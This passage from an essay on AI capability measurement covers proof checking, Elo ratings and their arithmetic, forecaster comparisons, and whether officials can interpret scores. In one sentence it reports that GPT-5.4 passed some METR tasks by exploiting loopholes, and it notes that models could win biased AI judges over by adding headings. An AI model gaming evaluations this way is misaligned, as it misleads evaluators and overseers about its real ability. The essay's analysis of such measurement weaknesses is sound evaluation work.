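Checking proofs of open problems is less useful for comparing models. Proving one famous conjecture shows that a system can do something extraordinary, but failing to prove another might only mean that the second was harder or false. To rank models, testers would need many open problems, and they wouldn't know in advance how difficult each one was. Checking a proof also doesn't reveal who deserves the credit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

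Most other automatic checks are easier to fool than a proof checker. A program can pass every test its author wrote and still be wrong, and GPT-5.4 passed some of METR's tasks by exploiting loopholes. Much important work has no automatic check. In Chandra and colleagues' account of physics, a result that a machine can verify appears only late, after somebody has chosen the theory and the question.

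### Ratings from contests

Models can also compete with each other, as chess players do. The Elo system, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, gives every player a rating and predicts results from the difference. If player A's rating is d points higher than player B's, A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a 200-point gap:

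- d / 400 = 0.5
- 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.316
- E = 1 / 1.316 ≈ 0.76

A should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games, for instance by winning 60, drawing 32 and losing 8. A 400-point gap gives an expected score of about 91%.

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was surprising. In a common version, the change is 32 times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If A is expected to score 76% against B, A gains about eight points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss. If A keeps scoring more than 76%, the gap between their ratings grows until the expected score matches the results.

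The formula is the one item response theory uses for test questions, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. A fixed set of questions becomes too easy as models improve, but new models can serve as stronger opponents.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a 200-point gap could separate two beginners or two grandmasters. Similarly, if two models write plans for sabotaging a water supply and judges prefer the first model's plan 76% of the time, the ratings wouldn't show whether either model's plans might work. What a rating measures also depends on how the winners are chosen. If AI judges with the biases Soumik found choose them, a model could gain points by using more headings.

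A forecaster's accuracy depends partly on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters can therefore only be compared with one another, and we can get a sense of their absolute level only by including groups whose ability we already understand, such as the general public or CIA analysts.

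Testers could do the same with Elo ratings by entering some people in the contest. But the people's results become less informative as models pull ahead. A person rated 800 points below a model should score about one point in 100 games, and a person rated 1,200 points below about one in 1,000. After 100 games, it would be hard to tell the two gaps apart.

### Would policymakers understand the scores?

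A serious objection to measures with no human reference is that a minister who hears that a model's rating has risen from 1,450 to 1,650 can't tell whether anything needs to be done. Nguyen and Fithian make a similar point when they compare METR's time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index can cover more kinds of test, but its units are harder to interpret than hours of human work. They also credit METR's chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. A rating with no human reference seems unlikely to have had that effect.

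A high position on an index can also hide what a model still can't do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes one such index. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The main reply is that a human reference can suggest a ceiling that doesn't exist. If the top line on a chart is labelled "expert", a reader may think a model that reaches it has little left to gain. Chess programs kept improving for decades after they beat the world champion. In Metaculus's contest, a score of zero means the bots are as good as the professionals, but it isn't the highest score they can get. If the professionals typically give the actual outcome a probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster would beat them by about 36 points,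 which is more than the bots have gained since 2024.

METR's horizon has no upper limit of this kind, but it depends on timing people, which is impossible for tasks no one has completed. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without proving it, so there is no human completion time to plot. Measuring capability in hours can also mislead readers. Newsroom America cites MIT Technology Review as saying that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart, and many readers would mistakenly take a 12-hour horizon to mean that a model can work unsupervised for 12 hours.

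The objection is right that officials need something familiar to compare a score with, but it doesn't have to be human performance. If a model can break into 40 of 50 hospital networks set up for a test, a health minister will understand the danger without knowing how many a human hacker could have broken into.
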